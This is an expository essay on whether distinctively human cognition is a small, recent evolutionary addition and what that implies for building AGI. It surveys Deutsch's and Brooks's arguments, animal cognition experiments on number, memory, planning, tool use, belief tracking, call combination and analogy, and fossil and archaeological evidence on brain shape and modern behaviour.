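# How recent and how modular human cognitive capacities are, and what this implies for designing AI

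## The argument that human intelligence is a small, late addition

Humans speak grammatical languages, prove theorems and build rockets, and no other living animal does any of these things. The abilities behind them came late. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years. The human line split from the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos six to seven million years ago, and people began writing a little over five thousand years ago. The human line has existed for little more than one per cent of the history of nervous systems, and writing for about a thousandth of one per cent.

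Some researchers in physics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this chronology that the difference between apes and humans must be small, because it evolved in so little time. They conclude that people trying to build a machine with human intelligence may have less left to discover than it seems. Others accept the chronology and conclude that the hard part is matching the intelligence of an ape, or even a mouse. Still others doubt that the difference is small, that it can be separated from the rest of the brain, or that it lies in the brain's inherited design at all, since people learn so much from one another.

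### Terms

A *capacity* is something a mind can do, and a *mechanism* is the process that does it. A person and a pocket calculator can both add, but they use different mechanisms. Old tools and behavioural tests reveal capacities, whereas an engineer needs to know the mechanisms. A new capacity does not always need a new mechanism. Reading, for example, is a recent capacity, but readers see the page using much older parts of the brain.

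"Recent" has two senses. A capacity is *biologically recent* if it rests on genetic changes that occurred on the human line, such as those that enlarged the brain to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A capacity is *culturally recent* if people invented it and pass it on by learning, with no genetic change. Writing is the standard example. Children whose great-grandparents had no script learn to read as readily as other children.

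*Design space* is the set of possible designs from which evolution or an engineer selects, and a *search* is any process that works through it. If a design is fixed by twenty yes-or-no choices, the space holds 2<sup>20</sup> designs, about a million, and a computer can try them all. With a hundred choices, it holds about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a search will finish only if partial successes guide it. A mind is *modular* to the extent that it consists of distinct parts with distinct jobs.

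### The five premises

No single author sets out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from the writings of several people, most of whom hold only some of its premises.

1. The abilities that distinguish humans from other apes are recent.
2. There was so little time that evolution could add only a small amount of new brain design.
3. The addition is separable from what came before it.
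4. Machines can already reproduce the older base, or can do without it.
5. What was a small addition for evolution is a tractable search for engineers.

If all five hold, a manageable search should turn up the design of a machine with human-level intelligence.

The second premise is relevant only if "recent" in the first means *biologically* recent. If an ability is purely cultural, the short time since it appeared puts no limit on brain design, because the brain did not have to change. The third premise rules out the possibility that the human addition consists of thousands of slight adjustments to old parts. Such an addition could be small in total and still contain no separate part for an engineer to copy. The fifth premise compares unlike processes, because natural selection tried its variations on millions of animals that already worked, while an engineer tries them on a machine that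 may lack most of what those animals had.

### Deutsch: perhaps one missing idea

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, gave the boldest version of this argument in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) also published in abridged form. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human thought. Deutsch thought the field had made no progress in sixty years.

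Deutsch begins by claiming that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. In his view, programmers lack an understanding of one ability, the creation of new explanations. He takes his account of that ability from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. Deutsch holds that apes lack the ability entirely. He cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he reads as showing that apes learn useful behaviours from each other without ever understanding what the behaviours are for.

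Deutsch argues that because humans have this ability and apes do not, the information for achieving it must lie in "the relatively tiny number of differences" between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

Deutsch supports the second premise by counting differences in DNA, whereas others count years. His conclusion also depends heavily on the claim that the human ability is different in kind. If human thought were ape thought with more memory and a longer childhood, the genetic difference could be just as small, but there would be no single idea to find. A short stretch of DNA also limits the length of the instructions that changed, but it does not show that the change amounts to one principle or that a person could state that principle.

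Deutsch also holds the fifth premise in an unusual form, because he thinks the search must be philosophical work by people and denies that a computer could do it by brute force. In the fuller text of the essay, as commenters quote it in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, he rejects evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that generate, score and select other programs. He argues that something has to judge whether each candidate thinks like a person, and that the judge would need the ability the search is meant to find. One commenter answered that natural selection produced human intelligence with no such judge. A scoring rule need only tell slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones, and the commenter suggested using games such as Go and poker, or simulated hunting and social manoeuvring. This reply refutes the claim that the search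 is impossible in principle, but it does not establish how long the search would take, which is what the fifth premise is about.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him that a machine has the ability, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters to him because he believes human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations.

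### Nobody knew how to build a chimpanzee

If humans are chimpanzees plus something small, an engineer who wants to add the small thing first needs the chimpanzee, and in 2012 nobody knew how to make one. A commenter in the LessWrong thread made this objection by supposing that intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have A, B and C while humans have all four. D may be tiny, but it is not intelligence by itself. The two genomes are close enough that a genetic engineer who wanted a cleverer chimpanzee would have few genes to change, but that doesn't help someone who starts with a computer.

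The point can be put in terms of *design information*, the number of bits needed to specify the inherited plan of a brain. Write I(H) for the design information of a human brain, I(C) for a chimpanzee's, and I(H|C) for the information needed to turn the second plan into the first. Then, roughly,

I(H) ≤ I(C) + I(H|C).

Deutsch's evidence from DNA concerns only the last term. An engineer has to supply a different quantity, I(H|M), where M is whatever machines can already do. This is small only if M includes what the chimpanzee contributes, or if a machine can reach the same abilities without that contribution. Similarly, a ten-line software patch can make a program much better but does nothing on a computer that lacks the program.

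So the objection applies to the fourth premise, not the first two. Deutsch says little in defence of that premise. He remarks that programmers could easily give a computer self-awareness in the behavioural sense, such as the ability to pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to learn something about itself. But that is a small and unrepresentative sample of what a chimpanzee does, and it isn't evidence about abilities such as climbing through a canopy, finding ripe fruit or keeping track of allies.

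The thread contains two further objections to the claim that the information must be in the DNA. The mother's body might help to shape the foetus's brain, and culture might supply part of an adult's intelligence. The first objection weakens the claim only slightly, because human DNA also specifies the mother's body, so most of the information is still in the same small set of differences. The second is stronger, because a society can store far more than a genome's worth of knowledge in habits, tools and speech. If human intelligence depends on that store, a count of DNA differences leaves out a large part of the information behind it.

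### Brooks: start with the old part

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already used the evolutionary timeline to support the opposite research plan. His paper "Intelligence without representation" circulated in 1987 and was published in 1991. In it, Brooks listed the dates at which vertebrates, mammals, primates, humans, farming and writing arrived, and pointed out that the later dates are much closer together. He inferred that problem-solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are fairly simple once a creature can move about in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Evolution took far longer to develop moving and sensing, so Brooks judged them the harder part and told engineers to start there.

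Several of Brooks's dates need correcting. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) dates the emergence of vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and that of modern humans to only a few hundred thousand years ago. Brooks's date for modern humans is far from Zador's.

| Event | Brooks (years ago) | Present estimate (years ago) |
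|---|---|---|
| First vertebrates | 550 million | about 520 million |
| First mammals | 250 million | a little over 200 million |
| First primates | 120 million | roughly 65 to 80 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | about 300,000 |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | about 12,000 |
| Writing | under 5,000 | about 5,300 |

Brooks's 2.5 million years is close to the age of the genus *Homo*, whose early members had much smaller brains than living people. The second premise, however, depends on the time since the human line split from the chimpanzee line, because changes to the brain could have begun at any point after that. The split was six to seven million years ago, earlier than either date in the table. The corrected date seems to help the argument by making the last stretch about an eighth as long, but it covers even less of this period than Brooks's date does.

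The list also mixes biological events with cultural ones. Farming and writing required no new brain design that anyone has identified. Genetic evolution did not produce them, so their late arrival cannot show that they were easy to evolve. Without them, Brooks's case depends on language and reasoning, which are much harder to date.

Brooks followed his plan by building robots in layers. The bottom layer of control kept a robot from hitting things. He tested that layer until it worked, then added a second that made the robot wander and a third that sent it to explore distant places. Each new layer ran on top of the ones below, which kept running. This method applied the third premise to engineering, but it was not guaranteed to work. A retrospective with the same title as Brooks's paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a remark that evolution builds things up over time and that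 "maybe new accretions interfere with the lower levels". If that happened in the human brain, the late addition changed the old base it rests on, and an engineer could not treat the two as separate jobs.

### Where the two part

Deutsch and Brooks agree that what sets humans apart is recent and required little change in the brain. On the fourth premise, they disagree about whether machines need the abilities that humans share with apes. Deutsch thinks they don't, and that a programmer who understood how people create explanations could directly write a program that does so. Brooks thought they do, because these abilities make up most of intelligence and reasoning depends on them. He thought that machines did not yet have them and that building them was the main task.

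Brooks's side has had the more prominent recent defenders. Zador argues that if anyone builds a machine with the intelligence of a mouse, human intelligence "may be only a small step away". He also gives a reason that does not depend on dates, which is that neuroscientists have found no fundamentally new principle in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought abstract reasoning was a recent trick that only seems hard. Zador also explains why the older abilities might be hard to reproduce. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, so much of what animals can do must come from inherited wiring, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine.

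Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn from reward by trial and error), took a similar view in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". Patel objected that no squirrel makes semiconductors or goes to the moon, and that learning from one's elders has been essential to human success. Sutton accepted this account of cultural learning but still called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error.

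The record of AI since then does not fully support either side. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language, reasoning and common sense. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, have since made that judgment out of date for language and reasoning, without anyone first building an artificial mouse. That favours the view that a machine can do without the base. But the models learned from text written by people who had the base, so they may have acquired part of it indirectly. Sutton made a related objection to Patel, that such models mimic people who have a model of the world but do not have one themselves. Patel, who thought more highly of the models, granted that they still lacked the ability to keep learning from experience, which every mammal has, even as they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical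 Olympiad.

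## Which capacities humans share with other animals

An ability that humans share with chimpanzees is probably at least six million years old, while one that only humans have may be recent. Sorting abilities this way tests the first premise, that distinctively human abilities are recent, and shows how much of human cognition is older.

### Dating an ability without fossils

Thinking leaves no fossils, so researchers estimate when an ability evolved by comparing living species. They test several species for the ability, mark the ones that have it on the family tree, and infer which ancestors had it. *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* (Altschul, Beran and colleagues, 2019) explains this method and tries it out.

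When two species share an ability, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or each lineage may have evolved it separately (*convergent evolution*). Biologists usually prefer the explanation with fewer evolutionary changes. Suppose that humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all pass a test. A single gain in their common ancestor would explain this, whereas convergence would require five separate gains. Now suppose that only humans and crows pass. If they had inherited the ability from a common ancestor, the ancestors of monkeys, mice, lizards and chickens must all have lost it, so two separate gains are the simpler explanation.

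| Humans and... | Last common ancestor lived about (years ago) |
|---|---|
| chimpanzees and bonobos | 6–7 million |
| orangutans | 14 million |
| macaques and baboons | 25–30 million |
| rats and mice | 75–90 million |
| birds | 320 million |
| most living fish | over 400 million |
| insects and octopuses | over 550 million |

These dates give an ability's minimum age, and only if both species inherited it from a common ancestor. The method also cannot show whether an ability found only in humans is six million years old or sixty thousand, because every species that branched off the human line after the split from chimpanzees, including the Neanderthals, is extinct.

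### Number as a worked example

Many animals can tell which of two groups contains more things. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* lists experiments on mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. The ability is approximate. According to *The Sense of Number in Fish*, it typically follows Weber's law, which means that accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers. Telling 8 from 10 is therefore about as hard as telling 16 from 20. Human newborns can tell two sets apart if one has three times as many items as the other.

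In *Ordering of the numerosities 1 to 9 by monkeys* (1998), Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace showed that monkeys can also put numbers in order. They taught two rhesus macaques to touch pictures of one, two, three and four items in ascending order, then showed them pairs of pictures with five to nine items without rewarding correct answers. Both monkeys still touched the picture with fewer items first.

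Humans and macaques both have neurons in the cortex that respond most strongly to a particular number, and the natural explanation is that both species inherited their number sense from a common ancestor. A chapter in the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) compares such shared abilities to the ten fingers and toes that different primates have in common. On this reasoning, the number sense is at least 25 million years old.

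*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compares humans, macaques and crows on identical tests, which is rare in this field. All three could pick out a particular number of items, though with different accuracy. Crows also have neurons that respond to number, but these are in a forebrain that lacks the six-layered cortex of mammals and has evolved separately for 320 million years. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* sets out two possible explanations. A very early ancestor may have had the ability, because so many groups have it, or birds and mammals may have evolved it separately, because the brain regions involved differ so much. Behaviour alone cannot show which is right, so 25 million years remains the safe minimum age for the ability.

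Nunez (2017) argues that animals judge quantities but that this ability is not numerical, and that exact number depends on language and culture. If so, the ability to judge quantities, which humans share with other animals, is old, while arithmetic is a recent product of culture, like writing.

### Memory and planning

*Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (Clayton and Dickinson, 1998) reports the best-known test of animal memory for past events. Scrub jays hide food and dig it up later, and they prefer wax-moth larvae to peanuts, but only while the larvae are fresh. The experimenters let the birds hide both foods in different places and taught them that larvae are still good after 4 hours but have rotted after 124. Before each test they removed the food so that the birds could not find it by smell. Jays that had hidden larvae 4 hours earlier searched for larvae first,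 and jays that had hidden them 124 hours earlier searched for peanuts. A comparison group that had never found rotten larvae still searched for larvae after 124 hours.

The jays must have kept track of what they hid, where, and how long ago. Psychologists call this "episodic-like" memory because nobody can tell whether a jay relives the event the way a person may. In 2010, Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues adapted the test for seven chimpanzees, three orangutans and two bonobos, replacing the larvae with frozen juice that melted within an hour. The apes tended to choose the juice after five minutes and a grape after an hour. If these apes and humans inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it is at least 14 million years old. Rats have passed related tests, so it could be much older.

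Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call drew a similar conclusion about planning in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They gave five bonobos and five orangutans a choice of tools, only some of which would work on a feeding device that the apes could not yet reach. The apes often took a suitable tool away and brought it back an hour later to get the food. In a further test, the delay was 14 hours. Mulcahy and Call inferred that the beginnings of planning were present in the common ancestor of all great apes.

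However, an animal that carries a tool now and uses it later may not be imagining the future. Johan Lind's 2018 paper *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated experiments that test this behavior. The simulated animals had no picture of the future and learned only to value objects that had led to rewards, but they reproduced much of what apes and ravens had done.

### Making tools

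Tool making is the clearest example of convergence. Wild chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, some wild orangutans make probes to extract insects and seeds, and New Caledonian crows cut hooks and probes from plants. Yet most of the birds and mammals between crows and apes on the family tree make no tools.

In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave a captive crow called Betty a straight piece of wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. According to their *Shaping of hooks in New Caledonian crows*, she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket in nine of ten valid trials. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of the same species routinely bend plant stems when they make tools. Betty may therefore have applied a habit of her species to a new material, rather than having the sudden insight that many readers saw in her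 behavior.

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* cites such cases as evidence against the idea of a generally "smart" species. Skills such as tool use and taking another's perspective can evolve independently, so an animal may excel at one and do badly at the other.

### Tracking what others know

An animal that understands beliefs should be able to predict what someone with a false belief will do. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested this by showing films to about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recording where they looked (*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*). In one film, a man watches an actor in an ape suit hide a stone in one of two boxes. The man leaves, the actor takes the stone away, and the man returns. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box before he reached for one, 17 looked first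 at the box where he would wrongly expect the stone to be. In a version with a person hiding in a haystack, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the wrongly expected hiding place.

The apes could have done this by using the simple rule that people search where they last saw something. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2019 by putting the man behind a barrier. Some apes had learned from their own experience that the barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through, although both kinds looked the same in the film. Only the first group expected the man to make the mistake, which is hard to explain by a rule about visible behaviour.

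Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes act on such knowledge to help a partner. An assistant hid food under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. The bonobo's human partner sat behind a barrier that was either solid or had a window. The partner then waited ten seconds before choosing a cup, and if he found the food, the bonobo got it. Three male bonobos each had 24 trials with each barrier. The odds of them pointing to the food were about three and a half times as high when the partner had not seen it hidden, and they also pointed sooner. One bonobo took part in a control test and pointed much less when no partner was there, so he was not just reaching for the food.

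The primatologist Catherine Crockford called the work valuable and considered the effect clear in at least two of the three bonobos (Michigan Public, 2025). Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replied that much larger samples of apes had not shown the effect, and suggested that only humans adapt their messages to what a partner knows. Townrow and Krupenye attribute the earlier failures to apes being poor at pointing or having no reason to expect help. Their explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the ability appears only under favourable conditions. A stricter test would check whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to search, or look surprised when that person guesses correctly among fifty hiding places.

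### Combining calls

Humans combine words into phrases whose meaning depends on the parts. In some phrases the meanings add up, so a French chemist is both French and a chemist. In others, one word changes the meaning of the other, so a fake chemist is not a chemist. Linguists call the second kind *nontrivial* compositionality, and many thought that animals lacked it.

For *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos. They followed 30 adults in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for five months and recorded almost a thousand vocalisations, according to Projeto GAP's *Bonobos use a kind of syntax once thought to be unique*. They inferred the meaning of each call from what was happening at the time. All seven common call types appeared in combinations. Four combinations had meanings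 related to those of their parts, and three of these were nontrivial, as Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* explains. One is a peep followed by a whistle, which bonobos use in tense situations such as sex and displays of dominance.

Townsend concludes in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* that human ancestors were already combining calls extensively at least seven million years ago. That does not follow from the bonobo data alone, because call combination has evolved more than once. In 2016 Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues played recordings to Japanese great tits, small songbirds that have one call for "look out for danger" and another for "come here". The birds looked out for danger and approached when they heard the two calls in the usual order, but rarely did both when the order was reversed. This playback experiment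 showed that listeners use the combination, which cannot be established just by recording bonobo calls.

Crows also do well with nested sequences, in which one pair of items sits inside another, like brackets within brackets. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* reports that when crows first saw new lists of brackets, they nested them in about 40 per cent of their responses, about as often as children of three and four did. Macaques did worse at first but caught up after extra training. If researchers had stopped before that training, they might have wrongly concluded that macaques lack the ability.

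### Weighing evidence and following pretence

Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees clues about which container held food, then clues that pointed to a different one. They report in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) that the animals kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and switched when it was stronger.

The last of the five experiments was the most demanding, because it undermined the first clue. The chimpanzees learned that a piece of apple behind a window was just a picture, as ScienceAlert describes, or that a rattling noise had come from a stone. In the comparison trials, the new information left the original clue intact. For example, the chimpanzees found a leaf, which could not have made the noise. They changed their choice more often after the stone or the picture, which a simple preference for the newest clue cannot easily explain.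 The effect was similar for sight and sound, according to a 2026 conference abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Schleihauf still sees a difference from humans, who "give and ask for reasons", as she told Scientific American in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*.

The evidence on pretence comes from a single animal, a bonobo named Kanzi. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye describe pouring imaginary juice between containers and asking Kanzi where it was. He picked the correct place more often than he would have by chance. He might have thought the juice was real, so they also offered him a choice between real and pretend juice. He preferred the real juice, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?* reports, and a test with grapes gave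 a similar result.

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli told Scientific American that Kanzi may merely have noticed which cup the researcher had not touched. Paul Harris, who studies pretence in children, pointed out in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that two-year-olds do much more than follow someone else's pretence, since they invent their own. Kanzi died in March 2025, and researchers now hope to test apes that lack his human upbringing and language training, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

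### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

Kanzi was also one of the three bonobos in the pointing study, so two of the newest findings about apes depend partly on the same unusual animal. Results from a human-reared bonobo show what a bonobo brain can learn to do, which matters for dating the mechanism, but not what bonobos normally do. Altschul and colleagues raise a related problem. Apes at one Leipzig research centre appeared in about 250 papers between 2006 and 2016, so they have had far more practice with cups and hidden food than most apes.

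Most of the experiments above tested one to three species. Altschul and colleagues tested more, with 176 primates of 12 species at 11 sites. Each animal had to remember for up to 30 seconds which of three cups hid food. Closely related species performed similarly, as we would expect if they inherited their memory abilities. But statistical methods for reconstructing ancestors work poorly with fewer than 20 species.

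Testing more animals would not settle whether two species pass a test by the same mechanism. Barton and Barrett argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that thinking cannot be separated from the body that does it. For example, human babies of a certain age search for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Psychologists took this as a sign that the babies lacked a stable concept of an object, but a baby who fails can pass if experimenters add weights to its arms or stand it upright. Octopuses also solve problems, yet most of their neurons are in their arms. Barton and Barrett accept that such animals behave intelligently, but warn against concluding that they think in the same way as vertebrates.

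This criticism weakens comparisons with crows and octopuses more than those with chimpanzees, whose bodies and brains resemble human ones. For an engineer, convergence between distantly related species suggests that several designs can produce the same capacity.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and animal minds differ profoundly in one way, despite their similarities. Many animals notice relations between things, such as two cups matching, but they claim that only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child, for example, understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues say there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of this ability in other animals.

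The nearest animal test is *relational matching*. An animal that sees the pair AA should choose BB over CD, because both AA and BB are pairs of identical things. If it sees EF, it should choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test, but Penn and colleagues point out that they could do so by matching the amount of variety in each picture. One measure of variety is entropy,

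H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the items that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4 bits, which makes them easy to tell apart. Two different icons have only 1 bit.

Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on sets of sixteen icons. When they cut the sample set to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were identical but fell to chance when they were different, as expected if the baboons were judging how varied the icons were.

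Animals in later studies did better. In 2011 Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned the task with pairs, after thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed it without training on that particular task. These results weaken the evidence from the first two baboons, but an animal can still match one low-variety pair to another without understanding analogy. Penn and colleagues argue that no result on this task could prove them wrong. A better test would use relations whose examples don't look alike, as with the nest and the doghouse. Sarah, a language-trained chimpanzee, solved some problems of that sort for David Premack's group, matching a key and lock with a can opener and can. But she was one animal with exceptional training, and researchers dispute how she solved them.

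If Penn and colleagues are right, many human achievements depend on one ability that other animals lack, much as Deutsch supposed. MacLean (2016) doubts that changes to any single cognitive system could explain these achievements, and thinks human cognition depends on a combination of mental representations and motives.

### Comparing abilities part by part

Sara Shettleworth, who wrote a standard textbook on animal cognition, answered such sweeping theories in a 2012 article, *Modularity, comparative cognition and human uniqueness*. She describes the human mind as a mosaic of processes, some shared with other species and some not, and argues for comparing them one at a time. People who count exactly still have the approximate number sense, so human number ability has an old part and a new part. Likewise, an ape may know that someone is unaware of something without being able to follow a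 chain such as "she thinks that he thinks that I know".

Her approach makes better use of the experiments because it does not take one success or failure as proof that an animal has or lacks a whole ability. It also changes the first premise, since only a part of language or planning may be recent, with the rest inherited from apes. A smaller recent addition would support the second premise, but it would also mean a larger inherited base, which would make the fourth premise harder to satisfy.

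Choosing which capacities to compare is difficult. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, say that the field is moving from looking for human abilities in other species to explaining each animal's own way of using information. The table below still uses human categories, and its ages assume that humans and the other primates named inherited each ability from their common ancestor.

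| Capacity | Likely minimum age | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number | 25–30 million years (macaques) | Strong for the behaviour; unclear whether birds and mammals inherited it from the same ancestor |
| Memory for what, where and when | 14 million years (orangutans) | Strong in jays, moderate in apes; no test of whether they relive events |
| Planning | 14 million years (orangutans) | Moderate for saving tools; weak for imagining the future |
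| Making tools | 6–7 million years (chimpanzees), or 14 million if orangutans inherited it too | Strong for the behaviour; separate origin in crows |
| Tracking what others know | 14 million years (orangutans) | Moderate for predicting actions; disputed for helping an ignorant partner |
| Combining calls | 6–7 million years (bonobos) | Moderate; no playback test of the bonobo combinations |
| Revising beliefs on evidence | 6–7 million years (chimpanzees) | Moderate; one series of experiments |
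| Following pretence | 6–7 million years (bonobos) | Weak; one human-reared animal |
| Reasoning about relations between relations | None established | Disputed; most animal successes have simpler explanations |

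## When distinctively human abilities appeared, and whether genes or culture produced them

Comparing living species cannot show when an ability that only humans have appeared, but skulls, tools and some DNA from extinct relatives narrow the range of dates. These remains also help to separate biological change from cultural change, since people can adopt a new tool without evolving a new kind of brain.

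### Brains in the fossil record

Brain volume, estimated from fossil skulls, grew about fourfold over the seven million years of the human line, but *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) describes the growth as highly irregular. Brains also grew larger independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, so a large brain is not unique to living humans. Neanderthal brains were slightly larger than ours.

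The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their brains were about 1,400 millilitres in volume, which is normal today, but their braincases were long and low. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) scanned skulls of different ages and compared virtual casts of the inside. The casts became rounder over time, with bulges over the parietal lobes (at the upper back of the brain) and the cerebellum (below and behind). According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), only fossils younger than 35,000 years have the fully modern shape, which the team estimates appeared between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

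The rounding of the braincase is the best fossil evidence for a late biological change in the human brain. But a cast of the inside of the braincase shows only the brain's outer surface, not its wiring, so nobody knows which abilities, if any, changed with the shape. In 2022 Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues proposed that the braincase became rounder because the face became smaller, not because the brain changed. The rounding was also gradual, which fits poorly with a sudden reorganisation.

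### Tools and pigments

Stone tools are older than large brains. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* attributes the tools from Lomekwi in Kenya to a species of *Australopithecus* with a brain of about 430 millilitres, close to a chimpanzee's. The later dates below come from *Thinking about possibilities*; *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, by the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks; and *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, by Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025).

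| Years ago | Find | Probable makers |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million | Stone tools at Lomekwi | *Australopithecus* |
| 1.8 million | Stone carried long distances for toolmaking | *Homo erectus* |
| 500,000 | Tools assembled from several parts | *Homo heidelbergensis* |
| 385,000 | Prepared-core tools in India | Unknown |
| 100,000 | Burials | Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* |
| 100,000 | Workshop for ochre, a mineral pigment, at Blombos Cave in South Africa | *Homo sapiens* |
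| 77,000 | Ochre engraved with regular patterns, also at Blombos | *Homo sapiens* |

A toolmaker makes a prepared-core tool by shaping a stone so that a later blow will strike off a flake of the intended form. This takes more planning than chipping at a stone until it has a sharp edge. Neanderthals and Africans both used the technique, and in a 2026 preprint the geneticist David Reich suggested that an expanding African population had brought it to the Neanderthals, along with African genes. Hawks objects that the Denisovans, a related population in Asia, also used the technique. Such tools lie in layers of Denisova Cave in Siberia that are 200,000 to 250,000 years old and also contain Denisovan DNA. Yet Denisovans seem to have received fewer African genes than Neanderthals did. If Hawks is right, techniques and genes did not always spread together.

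### A revolution or a long build-up

The Stanford archaeologist Richard Klein has argued for a sudden biological change. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, he proposes that a lucky mutation reorganised the brain about 45,000 years ago and made people more inventive, perhaps by giving them modern spoken language. In a later abstract on Stanford University's *Richard Klein* page, he allows for a set of genetic changes that would explain why new kinds of tools appeared abruptly in Africa 50,000 to 45,000 years ago and in Eurasia soon afterwards, and why the people who made them replaced everyone else.

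Klein's case depends on a high standard for earlier finds. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him as requiring "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from sealed layers. This guards against accidental scratches and objects that slipped down from younger layers. It also makes abilities look more recent than they were, because small groups leave few objects and most of those decay. The proposed mutation is also hard to test, because a change in the brain's wiring need not alter the skull's size or shape.

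McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, answered that the revolution was an illusion produced by concentrating on Europe. Blades, bone tools, fishing, long-distance trade and the use of pigment all appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, at sites far apart in place and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa had assembled modern behaviour gradually, beginning between 250,000 and 300,000 years ago, and later carried it elsewhere.

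More recent work has also weakened the idea of a steady build-up. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, found that innovations appeared at different times in different parts of Africa and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change. They found no point when a complete modern "package" appeared, and no direct link between these innovations and a change in the brain. They argue that people with similar mental capacities behaved differently depending on the size of their population and how well their groups were connected.

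Genes do not easily explain this pattern. A useful mutation that had spread to everyone would not vanish from one valley and reappear in another ten thousand years later, but a craft can disappear when the few people who know it die. Patchy excavation could produce some of the same gaps, so the pattern does not rule out a genetic contribution. Still, the appearance of a new kind of object is poor evidence that the brain had changed.

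### What Neanderthals did

Finds from Neanderthal sites also count against the idea that these abilities came from a late change confined to our species. *Have I Been Wrong About the Neanderthals?* (Mäkelä, 2026) describes two large rings that Neanderthals built about 176,000 years ago in Bruniquel Cave in France. They used more than 400 pieces of stalagmite and built the rings 336 metres beyond the reach of daylight. At Des-Cubierta, near Madrid, Neanderthals appear to have carried the skulls of bison, deer and rhinoceroses into a cave more than once.

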